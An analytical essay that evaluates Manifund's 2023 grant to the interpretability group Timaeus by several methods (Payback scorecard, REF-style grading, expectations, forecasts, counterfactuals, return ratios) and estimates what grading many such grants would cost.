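The team asked on Manifund for six months' funding to find out whether *developmental interpretability* was worth pursuing. Most interpretability researchers examine a neural network after training, but this team wanted to watch it change during training. It relied on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that connects how a model learns with the geometry of its possible settings. The team's main hypothesis was that networks acquire new internal structures in *phase transitions*, much as water freezes at a certain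 temperature.

The team promised to finish analysing these transitions in a well-known toy model and to do the same for induction heads, the parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns. The team would then look for transitions in various other models. It also promised a confidential assessment of whether the work could make AI more capable, and expected to produce new alignment techniques within two years.

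Timaeus (2024) reported four papers, a software package, a week-long conference in Oxford and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by February 2024. The grant did not pay for all of this. Timaeus notes that two of the papers were mostly or entirely complete before it launched. Its launch announcement already listed the paper on the toy model, so the team had finished the first output it promised within about two months of receiving the grant.

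The team called the project "a major success" in its closing report on Manifund. It had completed both named analyses but still had one part of the work on other models to do. The report does not mention the assessment of capability risk.

Timaeus (2025) reports that the organisation has grown to eight staff, that its methods work on models with billions of parameters, and that it has two projects with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. George Wang, whom Timaeus hired as a research assistant in 2023, became the lead author of a paper that a major machine learning conference selected as a "spotlight".

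A second request went less well. In 2024, Timaeus asked for $670,000 for *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a proposal to apply its methods to four safety problems, and received $80,680. In its final update, from August 2026, the group said it had not built the backdoor detector it had proposed, had never started its project on jailbreaking, and had left another project unpublished after other researchers took up some of the same ideas. Some of the work went into later papers.

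Most of the people who vouch for Timaeus are connected to it. Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, and became an adviser. Ryan Kidd, another regrantor, co-directs MATS, the programme where Hubinger mentored Hoogland. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who praised the team in 2024, advised it informally and ran the office where Hoogland worked. Gleave disclosed these ties and also gave the most useful criticism in the record. He had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice, and he did not know this one well enough to judge it.

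### A Payback scorecard with safety in place of health

To adapt the Payback framework, an assessor has to define a safety outcome before looking at the evidence. One possible definition is that an AI company or government changes how it trains, tests or releases an advanced model because of the research, and the change makes serious harm less likely.

The scores below run from 0 (no evidence of an effect) to 4 (an exceptional effect). One column covers the work up to February 2024, and the other covers everything Timaeus did before and through the merger.

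| Payback category | Main evidence | Grant period | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge production | Four papers and a software package at first; later papers at leading conferences | 2 | 3 |
| Research targeting and capacity building | A new team of six; later, similar work at the research group EleutherAI, and a founding role in Resolution | 3 | 4 |
| Informing policy and product development | Talks at AI companies; later, joint projects with the UK AI Security Institute | 0 | 1 |
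| Safety outcome | None shown | 0 | 0 |
| Broader economic and social benefits | None shown | 0 | 0 |

If an assessor reported only the last column, the regrantors would get credit for staff and papers that other funders paid for. But reporting only the grant period would leave out the main reason to fund a new team, which is that it may still exist in three years.

The zero for safety is the easiest score to defend, because the researchers agree with it. Timaeus wrote in early 2025 that its results did not yet show whether the science would improve safety. Four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus, and in June 2026 Resolution wrote that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. Three years is a short time for basic research, so the zero does not show that the grant failed.

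The scorecard also needs a separate entry for harm. The applicants thought there was little risk of speeding up AI in the first year, but were less confident about the longer term. An outsider who hasn't seen the confidential assessment can only enter "unknown".

### Reach and significance

A REF panel would ignore most of this record, because the people who used the work were mainly other researchers. It could consider the joint projects with the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that also funded one of the resulting papers. But nobody has shown that the institute tests models differently as a result. A strict panel might give one star, for a modest effect on a single organisation.

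A university writing the case study would emphasize the $160 million. Oxford presented Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk as an impact of its own research, and Melbourne, where the mathematician Daniel Murfet developed the approach, could do the same if it took part in such an exercise. The research plausibly made a distinct and material contribution to creating Resolution, and the sum is large enough to impress a panel. If the panel accepted a grant to researchers as a change outside academia, three stars would not be surprising.

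The one-star and three-star scores are based on the same facts but different rulings about what counts. Under either ruling, the panel would be grading the research rather than the $143,200 grant.

### Success against expectations

In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson, a Manifund employee, says that success meant finding out whether developmental interpretability was viable, rather than producing major results. By that standard, the grant was about as successful as expected. The team completed most of its planned work on time and reached an answer.

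The answer was less clear than Richardson suggests when he writes that the team's key insight about phase transitions seems to have been validated. Timaeus did find distinct stages in small language models, but they were not necessarily abrupt, and it began to call them "developmental stages". The researchers argue that the same theory covers both. A sceptic could reply that the original hypothesis was about sudden changes, and that the team widened it to fit the results. Deciding between these views would take a mathematician with no ties to Timaeus several days.

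The grade also depends on which expectation the assessor uses. In the proposal, the applicants predicted that their approach would become one of the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years. In Shallow Review's survey of the field, *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists it as a separate agenda with the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers. Hoogland and Murfet also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). This recognition is perhaps slightly less than the team hoped for. The promise of new alignment techniques within two years looks unmet, unless a better way of measuring a network counts as one. The organisation's growth, however, must have exceeded what anyone expected of a six-month project.

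### Forecasts that a regrantor could have written

The table gives six predictions that a regrantor could have made in August 2023, with probabilities for a cautious forecaster and a keen one.

| Prediction | Cautious | Keen | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on both named analyses appear by the end of February 2024 | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| The team finishes all the other promised analyses by then | 30% | 70% | No |
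| Another funder gives at least $100,000 by the end of 2023 | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| The team has raised $1 million in total by the end of June 2024 | 30% | 60% | No |
| An outside research group takes up the approach by the end of 2024 | 40% | 60% | Yes, according to Gleave |
| An AI company uses the methods to make a leading model safer by August 2026 | 5% | 30% | No |

The cautious forecaster's Brier score is 0.12 and the keen one's is 0.19. Both beat the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. These scores are not evidence of anyone's judgement, because it is easy to choose sensible probabilities after the event. Six predictions also reveal little, since a forecaster who was far too optimistic about money and deadlines still gets a respectable score.

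Only Timaeus and the people it consulted can say whether the team completed the assessment of capability risk, so a regrantor who wanted to score a prediction about it would have had to ask for at least private confirmation. Timaeus also hoped to pilot a course at the University of Melbourne in late 2024, but its review of that year does not mention one, so it is unclear whether the course ran.

### Why the grades disagree

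Suppose that the team had used its six months to show that developmental interpretability did not work, published the result and disbanded. The four methods would have responded very differently:

| Method | Grade for what happened | Grade if the idea had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Payback, grant period | Knowledge 2, capacity 3, safety 0 | Knowledge 2, capacity 2, safety 0 |
| REF | One star, or three if the money counts | Unclassified |
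| Against expectations | About as successful as expected | About as successful as expected |
| Forecasts (lower is better) | 0.12 cautious, 0.19 keen | 0.09 cautious, 0.22 keen |

The regrantors had paid for an answer, so by Richardson's standard a clear "no" would have been as useful to them as a "yes". The REF gives credit only for change outside academia, and a negative result would probably have caused none. The cautious forecaster would have scored better if the idea had failed, because no outside group would have taken it up. A funder should therefore not average forecast scores with grades for the grant's results.

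The grant earns no credit under any of the methods for making anyone safer. If a funder combined the scores into one overall grade, high marks for capacity and punctuality could easily hide the zero for safety.

### The $160 million trap

Dividing $160 million by $143,200 gives about 1,100, which would make this one of the best AI safety grants ever made. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates the return more carefully, treating the regrantors as early investors in a start-up. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At the resulting 53-fold return, the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had spent in total.

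The ratio falls each time an assessor takes account of something else:

| What the assessor counts | Dollars of later funding per dollar given |
|---|---|
| All $160 million, credited to the regrantors | 1,117 |
| Only the part of it that has no conditions | 754 |
| 20% of the $160 million, credited to the regrantors | 223 |
| The same 20%, shared among everyone who gave in 2023 | 53 |
| The same 20%, shared among known donors up to 2025 | about 7 |

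According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the total depends on successful hiring and how much computing power the organisation needs. The last row includes at least $4.4 million in donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $455,000 in late 2023, and by mid-2024 Timaeus had secured $800,000 from four sources, including Manifund. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records a further $1,557,000 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in January 2025, and Manifund reports another $2 million from the same funder that year. Counting all these donations equally is unfair to the people who took the earliest risk, but leaving out the later donations is worse, because they kept Timaeus going until the merger.

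The 20 per cent is a guess. Resolution's main attraction for a funder may have been Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and never worked for Timaeus. Asthma UK's assessors also guessed when they discounted follow-on funding, but even their lowest weight, 0.1, would still give the regrantors a ratio of 112.

The main problem is that the $160 million is a cost, and more careful division cannot fix that. The amount shows that Coefficient Giving believes Resolution may do valuable work. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) argues that groups like Resolution improve the odds of finding better alignment methods. But these are opinions about the future. Resolution itself says that all of its research bets could fail, and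 the 1,100 would be the same if they did.

The size of the grant also reflects how much Coefficient Giving had to spend, since it planned to more than double its AI safety giving in 2026. Without that growth, it might have offered Resolution much less, and the 2023 grant would then look worse even though nothing about Timaeus had changed.

Investors face a test that these donors don't, because a company that never makes a profit eventually loses its value. Manifund's comparison comes from the idea of an *impact market*. *What happened to impact markets* describes this as a way for non-profits to sell something like shares and later distribute prizes among their early funders. In such a market, someone would have to decide that the work had done $32 million worth of good before paying for it. Coefficient Giving has not made that judgement about Timaeus's past work.

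Another Manifund grant shows how misleading the measure can be. In 2023 its regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which later built early tests for scheming by AI models and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund estimates that this grant returned about tenfold, a fifth of its figure for Timaeus. Apollo's record comes much closer to the scorecard's safety outcome, but Apollo ranks lower because it already had $2 million from others and has since raised less.

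### Three ways things could have gone without the grant

The applicants wrote in 2023 that the research agenda "would not exist without us". Even if the agenda did depend on the researchers, it might have existed without the regrantors. Suppose everything Timaeus achieved between August 2023 and June 2026 is worth 100 points, spread evenly over those 34 months.

| Without the grant | What the grant added | Points | Capacity score, counting only that |
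|---|---|---|---|
| Another funder steps in after three months | Three months of work | 9 | 1 |
| The team starts a year later | Twelve months of work | 35 | 2 |
| The group never forms | Everything the researchers would not have done elsewhere | 60 | 4 |

The case in the first row is the most likely. The researchers had already sent similar requests to Lightspeed, another grant programme, and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid within months, when they applied to Manifund. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and Hoogland says only that the grant let the team start "months earlier".

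Even so, the later money might have depended on the earlier grant. Hoogland is fairly sure that the regrantors' public support helped persuade the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund agrees. Both have an interest in thinking so, but it would be easy to ask the people who made that decision. Funders also hold back when they expect somebody else to pay. In the comments on Manifund's post, one reader recalls a grantmaker at the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitting to this. A small funder who gives first can end the waiting, so without the earlier grant the delay might have been longer than three months.

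A year's delay could have lowered the grant's score by more than 35 points. Timaeus would have been only five months old when Open Philanthropy looked at it in January 2025, and it might have been too small to join Resolution as a partner. But the loss would have been smaller if the slow start had led the team to drop weaker projects.

If the group had never formed, some of its work would still have appeared, because Murfet had a tenured post and a research group in Melbourne and had proposed the approach before anyone applied for the grant. In the table, that work is assumed to be worth 40 of the 100 points.

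If an assessor gives the three cases probabilities of 75, 15 and 10 per cent, the grant scores (0.75 × 9) + (0.15 × 35) + (0.10 × 60) = 18 points. A third of those points come from the least likely case. Raising its probability from 10 to 20 per cent, and lowering the first to 65, would add about five points. Asking Hoogland for an hour about what he would have done without the money could therefore improve the estimate more than a day of reading papers.

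Manifund argues that even three months is very valuable, because one published scenario gives the leading AI company a three-month lead when it automates its research, but an earlier start in 2023 helps in that scenario only if it makes a usable method available three months earlier at the critical moment. Timaeus has not yet produced a method that AI companies rely on.

### The cost of grading 200 grants

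Grading this grant is easier than usual because so many of the documents are public. The estimates below are for a typical grant and assume a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year.

| Method | Hours per grant | Hours for 200 grants | Years of one person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payback case study | 55 | 11,000 | 6.9 |
| REF-style case study | 42 | 8,400 | 5.3 |
| Comparison with expectations | 4 | 800 | 0.5 |
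| Six forecasts | 2 | 400 | 0.25 |

The Payback figure includes about five and a half days for analysis, as in Kalucy's Australian trial, plus five hours for interviews and an hour each for nine panel members. The REF figure includes the five days that universities needed in the pilot, plus an hour each for four readers. If grantees spent 30 days polishing each case study, as universities did once funding depended on them, assessing the same 200 grants would take almost 29 years of work. The other two figures are guesses that include time for a colleague to check each grade and for an email to any grantee who seems to have produced nothing.

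At $100 an hour, Payback case studies of 200 grants would cost $1.1 million, or $5,500 each. That is about 4 per cent of a grant the size of this one, and only 0.3 per cent of the average grant Coefficient Giving made in 2025. A funder of individuals could hardly justify the expense. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, paid out $12.16 million through 327 grants in 16 months, an average of $37,000 each (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023), and case studies would cost 15 per cent of that.

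A funder could instead use forecasts and compare results with expectations for all 200 grants, and write case studies of ten apparent successes and ten grants drawn at random. That would take 2,300 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's time. Timaeus would be among the apparent successes, and the random draw would show how many similar teams received a first grant and then disappeared.

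Language models can further reduce the hours an evaluation takes, since a model can read 200 closing reports in an afternoon. Manifund asked an AI tool to rank all of its past regrants and featured the tool's top five in its fundraising appeal. But grantees write the closing reports, and this team described its project as a major success without mentioning the risk assessment, so someone still has to call the people who might have used the work.

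Hubinger and Kidd know more about the Timaeus grant than almost anyone, so an assessor should interview them both, but neither should choose the grade. Kidd has disclosed that his own future as a regrantor probably depends on whether his grants succeed. He did so when he helped to pay for public analysis of AI safety organisations' impact, which he has called for more of, and he asked the analyst to publish the main results so that others could spot mistakes.
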